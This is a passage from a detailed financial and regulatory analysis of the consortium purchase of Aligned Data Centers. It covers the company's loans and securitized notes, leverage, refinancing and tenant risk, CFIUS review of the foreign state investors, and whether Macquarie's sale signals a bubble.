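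Blackstone's credit and insurance business is one of Aligned's development lenders. In March 2024 it provided an initial $600 million for SLC-02, a campus near Salt Lake City. The loan was senior and secured, so Blackstone has a claim on specified property and ranks ahead of other creditors for repayment. Blackstone later enlarged the facility, with commitments of more than $1 billion, according to Converge Digest's *Aligned Secures $1B Blackstone Financing to Accelerate 5 GW Expansion*. It isn't clear whether that figure includes the original $600 million. Other parts of Blackstone own QTS and led the purchase of AirTrunk, both of which compete with Aligned.

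The $2.58 billion credit facility of March 2026 is revolving, so Aligned can borrow, repay and borrow again up to the limit. It lasts three years, and two one-year extensions could take it to March 2031. Six sites in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia secure it. Aligned can add and remove sites, so it could replace a finished building with a newer project and finance the finished one with bonds. Aligned also intends to raise the limit as it develops more sites.

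Insurers, pension funds and other institutions supplied the money. PGIM, the investment arm of the insurer Prudential Financial, is the only lender publicly named, and it confirmed its role to Bloomberg. Meghan Baivier, Aligned's chief financial officer, told Commercial Property Executive that the facility suits projects "more advanced in both leasing and capital expenditure". Aligned still needs equity or other lenders for earlier, riskier work.

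Adding these amounts would not give Aligned's total debt, which the company does not publish. Some are borrowing limits that Aligned may not have reached, some may overlap, and Aligned has used newer loans to repay older ones.

### Why insurers want an investment-grade rating

Life insurers collect premiums long before they pay most claims, and invest the money in the meantime. A data center with a long lease suits them because the rent is fairly predictable. But regulators require insurers to hold capital (money of their own, beyond what they expect to pay in claims) against possible losses on their investments, and to hold more of it for riskier investments.

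The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), made up of US state insurance regulators, helps set these requirements by assigning bonds and loans to risk categories. Milbank (2026), which advised the lenders, reports that the lenders and Aligned structured the March facility so that the NAIC would classify it as investment grade.

Suppose an insurer lends $100 million and must hold $1.5 million of capital if the loan is investment grade, or $4.5 million if it isn't. To earn 10% a year on the extra $3 million, the insurer would need another $300,000 a year, or about 0.3 percentage points more interest on the loan, before charging anything for the greater chance of default. On $2.58 billion of borrowing, that would cost Aligned nearly $8 million a year. The real capital charges depend on the exact category and the type of insurer.

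Neither Milbank nor Aligned reported that the NAIC had made its decision. An investment-grade category would apply only to this facility, so Aligned as a company could still be a riskier borrower.

### Bonds backed by rent

In a securitization, a landlord moves finished data centers and their leases into a separate subsidiary, which sells bonds to investors. The subsidiary collects the rent and pays its running costs and the interest before it passes anything to the parent. If the subsidiary can't pay, the bondholders have a claim on its data centers, as Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* explains. The separation is meant to protect bondholders if the parent fails, for example because of a loss on an unfinished site. Investors can therefore lend based on the tenants' credit, which often lowers the interest rate, according to Data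 Center Frontier's *Aligned’s Big Green Funding*.

Aligned first borrowed this way in 2021, when it issued $1.35 billion of notes. Commercial Property Executive's *$1.4B Data Center Issue Sets Record* covered the sale, which had three parts:

- $1.05 billion of term notes, rated A-
- $150 million of variable funding notes, which work like a credit line, also rated A-
- $150 million of lower-ranking notes, rated BBB

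The lower-ranking notes take losses first, so their buyers normally receive more interest. By issuing both kinds, the company can sell the safer notes to cautious investors and still borrow more in total.

By late 2023 Aligned had issued four series of notes against the same collateral, according to CRA's *Data center valuations and potential disputes* (2026). This arrangement, which the industry calls a master trust, lets Aligned add buildings and issue more notes without creating a new structure each time. Holders of the older notes get a claim on any new buildings but share all the collateral with the new lenders.

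Aligned issued its next series in July 2026, a week after the sale to the consortium closed. It raised $1.183 billion, up from a planned $905 million, in Class A-2-I and lower-ranking Class B notes. Aligned did not say whether the four campuses backing these notes belonged to the older shared pool. The money will go toward new development, required reserves, and debts that are coming due. Those debts may include the 2021 notes, since such notes typically have a repayment date five or seven years after issue.

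Aligned did not announce the ratings, interest rates or ratio of debt to property value for the 2026 notes, and no rating report on them appears to be public. Other deals are the best available guide to their ratings. GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* (2026) counted 70 sets of data center notes on Standard & Poor's list for 2020 to 2025. The agency had rated 42 of them A-, 12 A and none higher. Moody's and Fitch have given some data center notes AAA, the top rating, so the ratings on Aligned's new notes would depend partly on which agencies it hired.

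The ratio of debt to value also depends on which value is used. CRA found that the pools behind such notes had an average appraised value of $2.24 billion but an average liquidation value of $1.13 billion. If Aligned's four campuses matched those averages and backed no other debt, $1.183 billion of debt would be 53% of their appraised value and 105% of their liquidation value. The bondholders would look well protected as long as the tenants stayed, but could lose money if they had to sell the buildings in a liquidation. S&P Global's *Data Center Securitizations* (2024) estimates both the income from leases and the proceeds from selling the properties.

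### How borrowing changes the owners' returns

The use of debt to buy more than equity alone could pay for is called leverage. The previous section showed how it would magnify AIP's losses at its target of 70% debt. The general rule is:

*percentage loss of equity = percentage fall in asset value ÷ equity's share of the total*

| Debt as a share of asset value | Loss of equity if assets fall 10% | Fall in assets that wipes out the equity |
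|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 70% | 33% | 30% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |

Gains grow in the same proportion. At 70% debt, a 10% rise in value would increase the owners' equity by a third.

Borrowing also affects the owners' yearly return. Suppose $100 of data centers earns $7 a year, in line with the 7% cap rate on Blackstone's Amazon purchase, and the owners have borrowed $70 at 6%. After $4.20 of interest, they keep $2.80 on $30 of equity, a return of 9.3%. If they must refinance at 8%, the interest rises to $5.60 and the return falls to 4.7%, less than the 7% they would have earned without borrowing.

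Aligned's own ratio of debt to value is not public. Debt made up about 58% of the money it raised at the start of 2025, but that figure covers only new funding, so the ratio for the whole company could be quite different.

In its closing announcement, Aligned Data Centers did not mention any debt raised for the purchase. If the buyers borrowed, they may have done so through a holding company that owns Aligned. Lenders to such a company normally rely on the money Aligned pays its owners. Aligned would have to pay its own lenders first, so the purchase debt would be riskier than Aligned's bonds.

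### What the $5 billion could build

The Real Deal, citing Bloomberg, reported that the consortium's $5 billion of growth capital is mainly for expanding capacity. How much capacity the money buys depends on construction costs and how much Aligned borrows in addition.

Recent bond sales suggest that many projects cost well over $10 million per megawatt. In Michigan, the $14 billion of notes for the 974 MW campus that Oracle has leased comes to $14.4 million per megawatt. Milbank (2026) reported in February that Fleet Data Centers had raised $3.8 billion toward a 230 MW project, or $16.5 million per megawatt. In May, Milbank (2026) reported that Fleet had raised another $4.6 billion toward a 230 MW project, or $20 million per megawatt. The Fleet notes cover only part of the cost of the projects, so the full cost must be higher. Some of the money may pay for interest during construction, and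 the projects may include equipment that Aligned's tenants would buy for themselves.

| Cost per MW | $5 billion with no debt | $5 billion of equity with 70% debt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 500 MW | 1,670 MW |
| $15 million | 330 MW | 1,110 MW |
| $20 million | 250 MW | 830 MW |

If Aligned borrows at AIP's target ratio, it could use the $5 billion to build between about an eighth and a quarter of the 6.4 GW that it counts as operational and planned. It could build more with equity recovered from finished buildings. But some of the $5 billion will probably go to land and electrical connections for sites that won't open for years, and Aligned has not published a schedule for spending it.

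### Debt on one tenant and one site

On 28 July 2026, the day Aligned announced its new notes, Meta and BlackRock announced a $14 billion data center venture, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta (META), BlackRock (BLK) Form $14 Billion AI Data Center Venture*. The venture is for the El Paso campus described in the previous section. BlackRock's 80% share of the $14 billion would be $11.2 billion, but its reported cash contribution was $4.9 billion, so borrowing will presumably pay for much of the rest. Repayment of that debt would depend on one site and, most likely, on one tenant, Meta.

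Aligned's lenders have more than one source of rent, so if a customer leaves one of the four campuses that back the July notes, the other customers keep paying. The Meta venture's lenders would depend almost entirely on Meta's ability to pay and on the terms under which it can leave. Their risk would be lower if Meta guaranteed the debt or promised to cover any fall in the campus's value.

Other recent deals show that a single site can get either a better or a worse rating than a group of sites:

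| Borrowing | Collateral | Debt per MW | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, $1.18 billion | Four campuses, 14 customers | Unknown | Not published |
| QTS, $3.25 billion on top of $4.3 billion | 12 finished data centers, 493.5 MW | $15.3 million | A+ |
| Cloud Capital, $520 million | One 80 MW data center, one hyperscaler | $6.5 million | AAA |
| Related Digital and Blackstone, $14 billion | One 974 MW campus under construction, leased to Oracle | $14.4 million | BBB |

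The QTS figures come from KBRA, which also rated the Michigan notes. w.media's *Cloud Capital closes US$ 520 million ABS financing deal for data center* (2026) reports that three agencies gave Cloud Capital's notes the top rating, although the debt depends on one building and one tenant. The low debt per megawatt probably helped, because the building could lose much of its value before the bondholders lost anything. The Michigan notes have more than twice as much debt per megawatt, and their buyers are also taking construction risk. The number of sites matters, but so do the tenant's credit, the amount of debt and whether the building is finished.

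A group of sites also protects investors less than the number of tenants suggests. GlobalCapital complains that the same few companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, appear in the collateral for different deals. An investor who buys notes from several landlords may therefore be lending against the same companies' rent.

### Refinancing

Investors expect Aligned to repay the July notes by their anticipated repayment date, five years after issue, usually with new borrowing. The legal deadline for such notes is often 30 or 35 years after issue, so missing the earlier date is not normally a default. If that happens, the terms usually raise the interest rate and divert spare rent from the owner to repaying the debt. Aligned would keep its buildings but lose the spare rent it had counted on to build new ones.

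According to GlobalCapital, borrowers on data center notes generally pay only interest until the anticipated date. If Aligned cannot refinance in 2031, it will still owe the full $1.183 billion. Bondholders would then depend on tenants wanting those buildings well into the 2030s or beyond. The QTS loans carry a similar risk. KBRA found that their full repayment depends on tenants renewing their leases. GlobalCapital defends Standard & Poor's caution on these grounds. The agency assumes about three recessions over 35 years, and the newest data centers have not yet been through one.

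Higher interest rates would be a problem even if every tenant stayed. In the Loudoun County example, a rise from 6% to 7% cut the debt the lease could support by about $103 million. An owner that had borrowed the full $723 million would have to supply that $103 million itself when the debt came due.

Investors have already become more selective about this kind of debt. In March 2026 QTS tried to sell seven-year and ten-year securitized notes, but investors showed little interest in the ten-year notes. QTS replaced those with five-year notes, whose senior portion paid 1.95 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to GlobalCapital's *Rapid QTS data center deal both a warning and a sign*. A later QTS offering paid 1.6 points above the benchmark, but the benchmark had risen by 0.75 points, so the total cost was about 0.4 points higher.

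In November QTS cut a planned debt sale from about $800 million to $300 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026). In July, by contrast, Aligned sold 30% more notes than it had planned. That doesn't guarantee it could do the same now, and the market for such debt is still young. Callahan, citing Barclays, puts outstanding data center securitizations at $61 billion in 2026, up from $4 billion in 2020.

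### Tenant default and late completion

Large tenants with investment-grade credit pay more than 90% of the rent behind the July notes, so a default there is unlikely in the near term. The risk is probably greater at sites Aligned has leased to neoclouds, such as the two buildings for Lambda in Plano and at Project Caprock. A neocloud can sign a long lease while its own customers commit for a much shorter time. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has a five-year, $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 backed by customer contracts that average about three years, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

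A neocloud with three-year contracts and a 15-year lease would have to renew or replace its customers four times before the lease ended. If demand for its computing fell, it might be unable to pay the rent. Aligned would still own the building and could look for another tenant, but it would have to keep paying interest on its loans in the meantime. Lambda's contracts may be longer than CoreWeave's.

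When a building is finished late, the landlord loses rent and pays more interest, because interest on a development loan starts as soon as the company draws the money. If Aligned had drawn $500 million at 7%, a six-month delay would add $17.5 million of interest. Many leases also let the tenant claim compensation or cancel if the landlord is very late, and a building that has lost its tenant is much harder to refinance.

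The revolving facility's lenders have limited their risk from delays like the one at Hillsboro by choosing projects where Aligned has already leased space and spent a good deal of its own money. The owners have much less protection at newer sites, where their equity pays for the early work and takes the first losses if power arrives late.

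## Foreign state investors and government approval

Aligned's new owners include investors that belong to three foreign governments. Abu Dhabi has the most direct interest because MGX bought its stake directly. Bloomberg reported that Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, set up MGX. Kuwait and Singapore invested through AIP, where the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) and Temasek are anchor investors. The US government can review a foreign investment in an American company and impose conditions on it or block it to protect national security. The extent of that power over this deal depends on shareholder rights that the buyers have not published.

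Foreign ownership was not new to Aligned. Macquarie is Australian, and some of its co-investors may have been state funds.

### Which deals CFIUS may review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, led by the Treasury, that examines foreign investments for risks to national security. A law firm's guide, Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), lists three kinds of deal that it may review:

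- a purchase that could give a foreign investor control of a US business
- a smaller investment in a business involved with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets certain access or decision-making rights
- a purchase or lease of property near certain ports, airports, military bases and other government sites

The Treasury's regulations define control broadly, as the power to decide important matters for a business, whether or not the investor uses that power. A majority of the votes gives control, but so can a dominant minority stake, board seats, a contract or an informal agreement with other owners. Important matters include selling major assets, closing a site, signing or ending large contracts, and appointing senior managers. The regulations set no fixed percentage of votes at which control begins. An investor with 10% or less of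 the votes is normally outside the rules, but only if it is passive.

The regulations also treat some vetoes as ordinary protection for a minority owner. An investor does not have control merely because it can block a sale of the whole company or stop the other owners from diluting its stake. A veto over budgets, big leases or the choice of chief executive is much more likely to count as control.

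For investments without control, the threshold is lower. The investor need only get a board seat, a right to send an observer, access to nonpublic technical information, or a say in decisions about the sensitive part of the business. But this lower threshold applies only to businesses in the sensitive categories, and Aligned may not be in one. The Treasury's list of covered infrastructure includes data centers at the landing points of undersea cables, but not data centers in general. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) notes that a data center may also qualify because it hosts sensitive personal data or supports government or defense customers. Aligned could reply that its tenants own the servers and therefore hold the data.

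Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. One exception is that an investor must file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of it and it is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in a business in the sensitive categories.

### Deadlines and conditions

Investors can file a short declaration, usually no more than five pages, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days. CFIUS may then clear the deal, ask for a full notice or decline to decide. A full notice starts a 45-day review, and CFIUS can add a 45-day investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in rare cases. If CFIUS refers the case to the president, he has 15 days to decide. If a foreign government controls the buyer, the law generally requires the 45-day investigation unless senior officials find that the deal poses no threat.

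These stages add up to at most 120 days, but preparing a notice and getting CFIUS to accept it also take time. Dechert advises companies to expect three and a half to five months in total. When time runs out, the parties often withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the review. This happened with 51 of the 207 notices in 2025, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

Outright prohibition is rare. In 2025, CFIUS approved 15 notices with conditions, parties abandoned the deals in another ten, and the president prohibited two deals. As conditions, CFIUS can limit who holds certain jobs, require a company to use approved suppliers, require foreign visitors to the company to get permission in advance, and reserve the right to approve later changes of ownership. Its latest annual report also mentions proxy agreements for the first time. Under such an agreement, people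 acceptable to the government exercise the foreign investor's voting rights, while the investor keeps its financial interest.

Enforcing all this is difficult. CFIUS monitored 234 agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, about half as many as the year before.

Investors who do not have to file with CFIUS may still want to, because the committee can look into a deal after it closes, and a clearance normally protects them from that. The law firm Covington reports that in 2025 the committee investigated 90 deals that nobody had filed, made official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

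### How the test applies to each investor

MGX is the likeliest of the three to meet the control test. Its possible positions would lead to quite different results:

| Rights MGX might have in Aligned | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| More than half the votes | Control |
| A third of the votes, with a veto over budgets, large leases or the choice of chief executive | Probably control |
| A third of the votes and a board seat, but BlackRock can outvote it on all important matters | Perhaps not control, but open to review if Aligned is in a sensitive category |
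| 10% of the votes or less, and no other role | Normally outside CFIUS's powers |

If MGX is the largest of only three shareholders, it owns more than a third of Aligned. If its voting rights match its stake, it is above the 25% threshold for mandatory filing. MGX would then have had to file if Aligned is in a sensitive category and Abu Dhabi's government owns at least 49% of MGX. That level of government ownership seems likely given who founded MGX. If Aligned is not in a sensitive category, filing was probably voluntary even if MGX gained control.

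Temasek's known interest is through AIP, which makes it much easier to keep passive. The regulations exempt some foreign investors in funds from the lower threshold. The main conditions are that an American general partner runs the fund alone and that the foreign investor cannot control the fund's decisions or see nonpublic technical information. Morgan Lewis says sovereign funds may choose to invest as limited partners for this reason.

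The exemption might not apply to AIP, because MGX may be one of its general partners. If so, an American partner would not run the fund alone, and Temasek and the KIA would have to rely on having no board seat, special access or say in Aligned's decisions. CFIUS might also count some of AIP's votes in Aligned toward MGX's influence.

Kuwait's position is less clear than Singapore's because Wren House, the KIA's infrastructure arm, may have bought shares in Aligned directly. If it did, CFIUS would look at Wren House's rights in Aligned as well as the KIA's participation in AIP.

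CFIUS can also consider foreign investors together when they have agreed to act together. If a shareholders' agreement required the three governments to vote as a bloc, they could have joint control, depending partly on the American-managed funds' share of the votes. Joining the same deal does not by itself make them one investor.

### What is on record about the approvals

Brazil's approval of the purchase seems to be the only one on public record. *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (BNamericas, 2026) reported it on 13 January, six months before the deal closed. The decision most likely came from CADE, Brazil's competition authority.

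Data Center Frontier's *BlackRock-Led Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers* (2025) comes closest to reporting a U.S. review by CFIUS. Its summary lists a review among the approvals the deal needed, but the article says only that one "is expected". This was a reasonable forecast the day after the announcement, but it does not show that anyone filed. CFIUS keeps filings confidential and does not announce individual clearances, so the lack of a public decision does not show whether it reviewed the deal.

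Milbank lists John Beahn, a national security partner, on its team for Wren House, and Skadden lists Michael Leiter, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, on its team for MGX. These lawyers might have prepared a filing or advised that none was necessary.

Aligned Data Centers did not mention any approval or condition when it announced the closing. It promised that Aligned would keep its "operational independence", but this does not show that the government demanded anything. Although the promise might resemble a CFIUS condition, buyers often make it to reassure managers and customers.

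Separately, American antitrust law requires buyers in most large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The agencies can demand more information or sue. If they do neither, the parties may close the deal, but the agencies have not approved it and can still challenge it later. The announcements do not mention an antitrust filing or its result. The agencies might have been interested in the buyers' holdings in other large American data center companies. MGX has a minority stake in Vantage, and GIP and the investment firm KKR bought CyrusOne in 2022.

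Mexico has a precedent for reviewing a deal involving Aligned. When Aligned bought ODATA, the companies notified the Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones, then the telecommunications regulator, which issued a ruling. A newer competition authority, the Comisión Nacional Antimonopolio, now handles mergers. Its *Primer Informe Trimestral 2026* (2026) reports that it decided 42 of them in the first quarter of 2026 and blocked one, Visa's purchase of a stake in the payment company Prosa. Aligned is not among the few cases the report discusses at length, but it could be among the others. No Mexican decision on the sale of Aligned seems to have attracted public notice.

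Chile requires companies to notify the authorities of deals above certain thresholds, but it has no general screening of foreign investment, according to Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). It is not public whether Aligned's business in Santiago is large enough to meet those thresholds.

Neither the buyers nor the sellers have explained why they closed three weeks after the first half of the year ended. A federal shutdown from February to the end of April 2026 left CFIUS with a large backlog, and Covington reports that complicated cases were affected most. If the committee was reviewing the purchase, the shutdown could easily have delayed closing by three weeks. Mexico's competition commission is a less likely cause, because it took an average of about 18 working days to review cases filed under the country's 2025 competition law, or 48 if it extended the deadline. But the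 delay may have had nothing to do with regulators, since a deal of this size also needs lenders and dozens of contracts to be ready on the same day.

### What a landlord can reach

The security argument against foreign state owners holds only if ownership gives a foreign government influence over the company, that influence gives it access to something sensitive, and it could use this access to harm the United States.

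MGX could plausibly give the United Arab Emirates (UAE) influence over Aligned. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so it is hard to treat MGX as an ordinary investor at a distance from the state. Morgan Lewis points out that sovereign funds vary a great deal in how close they are to their governments. An investor can also have influence without votes. Aligned will probably need more equity than the $5 billion its owners have promised, and managers tend to listen to an investor who may supply it. The case for influence is much weaker for a limited partner in AIP that has no contact with Aligned's managers.

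The premise about access depends on what a data center landlord normally controls:

| Item | Landlord's normal access | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Full control | Shutting down a tenant's computing |
| Visitor records and security cameras | Runs the systems in shared areas | Identifying a tenant's staff and suppliers |
| Tenants' names, leases and expansion plans | Knows them | Learning where important customers keep their servers |
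| Electricity use | Measures it for each tenant | Estimating how much computing a tenant has |
| Servers | May enter the hall, but does not operate the machines | Theft or tampering |
| Data and AI model weights | None | Copying them, after breaking into the tenant's systems |

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. A landlord like Aligned has no password to the servers that hold them. Tenants can also encrypt their storage, lock their racks and put their own cameras in the halls. Physical access still helps an attacker, because encryption protects stored files better than data a chip is using. But a foreign government would have to get a skilled person into the hall, probably more than once, without the tenant noticing. A stake in Aligned would make this somewhat easier, but it would still be difficult.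 A stake in a neocloud would be more useful, because neoclouds run the servers themselves.

Electricity readings are fairly easy to get and can indicate how many chips a tenant is running. Lambda's site in Kansas City has a little over 400 GPUs per megawatt. If a tenant with similar equipment drew another 9 MW, the landlord could guess that it had switched on about 3,750 more chips, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know.

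Cutting off power or cooling would do the most damage in the shortest time. It would also be obvious, ruin the owner's investment and invite the US government to step in, so it makes sense only in a serious crisis. Such a crisis with the UAE, an American partner, is hard to imagine at present, but the owners may hold Aligned for many years. Quiet collection of information about tenants is a more realistic worry. Concern about foreign state investors is therefore fairly well founded where an investor can see customer information or choose key staff and suppliers. There is little support for the claim that owning the building gives a government the AI models inside it.

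CFIUS could address much of this risk by imposing conditions. For example, it could require Aligned to withhold tenant records from foreign directors or to have an independent security officer approve visits and suppliers. No source reports that CFIUS imposed such conditions on this deal.

### The case for Gulf money and the critics of MGX

Supporters of Gulf investment point first to the cost of data centers, which exceeds $10 million per megawatt, so a few large campuses can use up even a very large fund. Sovereign funds can also wait decades for a return, and Morgan Lewis lists long-term contracted income among the reasons the sector appeals to them. At the closing, Aligned Data Centers made the case in patriotic terms, describing its sites as part of "American reindustrialization and technological leadership". Supporters argue that foreign governments carry much of the financial risk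 while the buildings and the tax revenue stay in the United States.

Supporters of Gulf investment in the United States also make a diplomatic argument, similar to one David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made in 2025 when defending chip sales to the region. Sacks argued that if Washington shut the Gulf states out of American AI, they would turn to China. The UAE promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

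These are good reasons to accept the money, but they don't justify giving the investor control, since a passive stake would bring in the same capital. However, an investor putting in billions of dollars will usually want a seat on the board.

One line of criticism concerns China. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that has two members on MGX's board. He cited its ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 denied any connection with the Chinese government or military, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings soon afterwards. When Microsoft invested in G42 that April, the two companies said a binding agreement backed the partnership and gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The agreement is a substantial reply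 to Gallagher, but outsiders cannot easily check how well G42 keeps its promises, and those promises do not cover MGX's investment in Aligned.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley raised a different objection in May 2025. MGX was using a digital currency called USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. President Trump's family owns part of World Liberty Financial, the company behind USD1, and the senators warned that a foreign government could be enriching the president while seeking favors from him. The White House has answered that there is no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. This does not fully answer the objection, because the family still benefits and the president has the final say over any deal that CFIUS refers to him. No public evidence connects the Binance payment with the purchase of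 Aligned.

### US policy on allied state investors

Trump's America First Investment Policy, issued on 21 February 2025, aims to restrict Chinese investment in strategic industries and to make investing easier for allies and partners that keep a "verifiable distance" from countries such as China. G42's sale of its Chinese holdings is the kind of step the policy encourages.

To put this into practice, the Treasury is testing a program to speed up reviews for investors it already knows. Morgan Lewis says the new policy may bring faster approvals for sovereign investments in data centers. But Covington reports that applicants must supply a great deal of information, and that the program has not noticeably changed how CFIUS treats risky deals so far. Dechert warns investors not to assume that taking part will shorten the legal deadlines or guarantee clearance.

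CFIUS does not appear to have relaxed its reviews in general. It cleared 66% of declarations in 2025, down from 78% in 2024, and asked for a full notice in about a quarter of cases. Investors from the UAE filed 18 notices in 2025, behind only those from China and Japan, so the committee has plenty of experience with them. Kirkland & Ellis, which also advised the buyers of Aligned, expects AI infrastructure, including data centers, to receive disproportionate attention in 2026.

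The Justice Department, which usually leads reviews of businesses that hold a lot of personal data, seems to be imposing conditions less often. It imposed them in 14% of the cases it led in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half its average over the previous five years. Covington attributes this partly to a more relaxed attitude toward investors without close ties to China or another country of concern. If CFIUS did review Aligned, the absence of such ties would probably have mattered more than the size of the stake.

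The purchase could also expose Aligned's later land purchases and construction to federal scrutiny. Covington reports that foreign land purchases near military bases are being examined more closely, and that the Department of Agriculture has a larger role in reviewing farmland deals. If MGX's rights amount to control, Aligned may itself count as a foreign buyer, and CFIUS could review its purchase of a new site near a base. The White House also wants to start monitoring certain "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign investor builds something new instead of buying an existing business. The rules could cover some of the campuses Aligned has yet to build, depending on how they define a foreign investor.

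## Why Macquarie sold, and whether the price is a sign of a bubble

The day after the parties announced the deal, Ben Way, the head of Macquarie Asset Management, said the sale was not a warning sign for data centers or AI. Murdoch (2025), in *Macquarie confident in AI, data centre future after US$40 billion Aligned sale*, reported his remark and growing fears of a bubble in both. Two months later, MacroBusiness' *Macquarie rings the bell on data centres* (2025) suggested that Macquarie might have sold near the top. It compared the company to Isaac Newton, who sold his South Sea Company shares early for a large profit, then bought back in and lost most of his money.

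### What would make the price a bubble

A data center's price is a bubble price if the rent a well-informed buyer could expect, after costs, is too low to justify it. Buyers may still pay such a price because they hope to resell the data center for more.

"Expect" here means an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a building has an 80% chance of being worth $120 million and a 20% chance of being worth $20 million. A price of $100 million equals that average, so it is fair even if the building turns out to be worth $20 million and the buyer loses most of the money. A later loss therefore does not prove there was a bubble.

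Heavy spending does not prove there is a bubble either. MacroBusiness points out that investment by the five biggest technology spenders had reached almost 1% of American GDP, but data center owners will do well if tenants pay enough rent for long enough.

The price a buyer can justify depends on how long the income lasts. Suppose a running megawatt earns $1.3 million in its first year, the middle of the three figures used earlier to value Aligned, and its earnings rise 2.75% a year, like the rent in Blackstone's Amazon deal. A buyer who wants a return of 8% a year could pay about $13 million for the first 15 years of that income. If the income grew forever, the buyer could pay about $24.8 million, or 19 times the first year's earnings. Nearly half of that value comes from the years after 15, when a typical first lease has ended.

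At a price of 15 times earnings, the buyer would still make 8% if income after year 15 were 45% lower than this pattern implies. At 25 times earnings, the buyer would make less than 8% even if the tenant never left. But a buyer willing to accept 6% could justify paying almost 31 times earnings. The example leaves out the cost of renovating the building, which would lower all of these values.

Aligned's rents and leased capacity are not public, so outsiders can't run this test on the company and have to rely on indirect signs, such as Macquarie's decision to sell.

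### Macquarie's reasons for selling

Way explained the sale mostly as a matter of timing. He told Reuters that Macquarie does not own businesses forever. It had owned Aligned for seven years, the company was "at a great spot to exit", and buyers were eager. He said Macquarie still believed in data centers and expected to keep making money from them.

Infrastructure funds usually have a fixed life, often ten to twelve years, and must eventually sell their investments. Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV had held its stake since 2018, so a sale by 2026 was normal. Its successor fund invested in 2020 and could probably have waited longer. It may have sold at the same time because the consortium wanted the whole company, or because Macquarie thought the price was very good.

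Aligned also needs much more equity for the sites it plans to build. An older fund has usually invested most of its money already, and putting more into one company would expose its investors to heavy losses if that company failed. New owners with $5 billion to add solve this problem. Way did not give this as a reason for the sale, but it fits the facts.

According to Murdoch, Macquarie's funds held about 50% of Aligned and their co-investors another 20%. The investors who held the remaining 30% or so must have sold as well, since the consortium bought all the equity. Some of them may have invested at the start of 2025, when Aligned raised more than $5 billion by issuing new shares. If the equity was worth $26 billion, as in the earlier invented example, the Macquarie funds' share was worth about $13 billion.

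The sale was also good publicity for Macquarie, which put Aligned on the cover of its next half-year report. Macquarie Group's shares rose 5.13% on the day of Way's interview, while the Australian market rose 0.9%. The rise added roughly A$4.2 billion to the group's market value, based on the about 379 million shares implied by its reported earnings per share. This is three times the performance fees the group recorded from all its funds that year, so if the sale caused most of the rise, shareholders probably also hoped it would help Macquarie raise its next funds.

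### How performance fees reward a sale

A fund manager's base fee is typically based on the amount investors have committed, minus what the manager has returned to them, so it rises little when a company in the fund becomes more valuable. The manager benefits from that gain through the performance fee, which is a share of the gain above an agreed benchmark.

Suppose a fund invests $100 million, and the manager gets 20% of any value above a benchmark that starts at that amount and grows 8% a year. After eight years the benchmark is $185 million. If the fund then sells the investment for $400 million, the manager earns 20% of the $215 million difference, or $43 million.

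If the manager waits another year, the benchmark rises to $200 million. The fee would then grow to $48 million if the investment gains 10%, or shrink to $32 million if it loses 10%. The manager would end up with $5 million more or $11 million less than by selling now, so with even odds it would do better to sell, even if it doesn't believe the investment is overpriced. Real fee agreements vary, and Macquarie's terms for Aligned are not public.

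Selling also costs the manager future base fees. Macquarie's base fees from private investments fell from A$1,460 million to A$1,453 million in the year to March 2026, and Macquarie Group (2026) names asset sales as one of the main reasons.

#### What the accounts attribute to Aligned

Macquarie Group (2025) reports performance fees of A$756 million for the half-year to September 2025, up 88% from a year earlier, and names Aligned's co-investors among the sources. For the full year to March 2026, performance fees rose 65% to A$1,381 million, and Macquarie Group names both Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV and Aligned's co-investors among the sources. That year, performance fees made up 29% of the asset management division's net operating income, and the division's profit rose 27% to A$2,602 million.

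Neither set of accounts gives an amount for Aligned. Several other funds contributed, so Aligned's part must be less than A$1,381 million, or about US$920 million at the exchange rate Macquarie used for AirTrunk. The fees from Aligned recorded by March 2026 were therefore less than 2.3% of the $40 billion. The people who arranged the sale could still receive very large sums if Macquarie shares such fees with them.

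The timing is a little surprising because the September half-year ended two weeks before the parties signed, and the deal did not close until July 2026. But a manager can record a performance fee before receiving it if the fee is very unlikely to be reversed, and Macquarie had a signed deal by the time it approved its half-year accounts in November. Some of the fees may instead have come from a rise in Aligned's appraised value. Any fee that depended on closing would belong in the half-year to September 2026, so the figures to March may not show everything Macquarie earned from Aligned.

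### Whether an informed seller's exit is a warning

The argument from Macquarie's exit is that the price was probably too high, because Macquarie knew Aligned better than any outsider did, would not have sold it for less than it was worth, and sold its entire stake.

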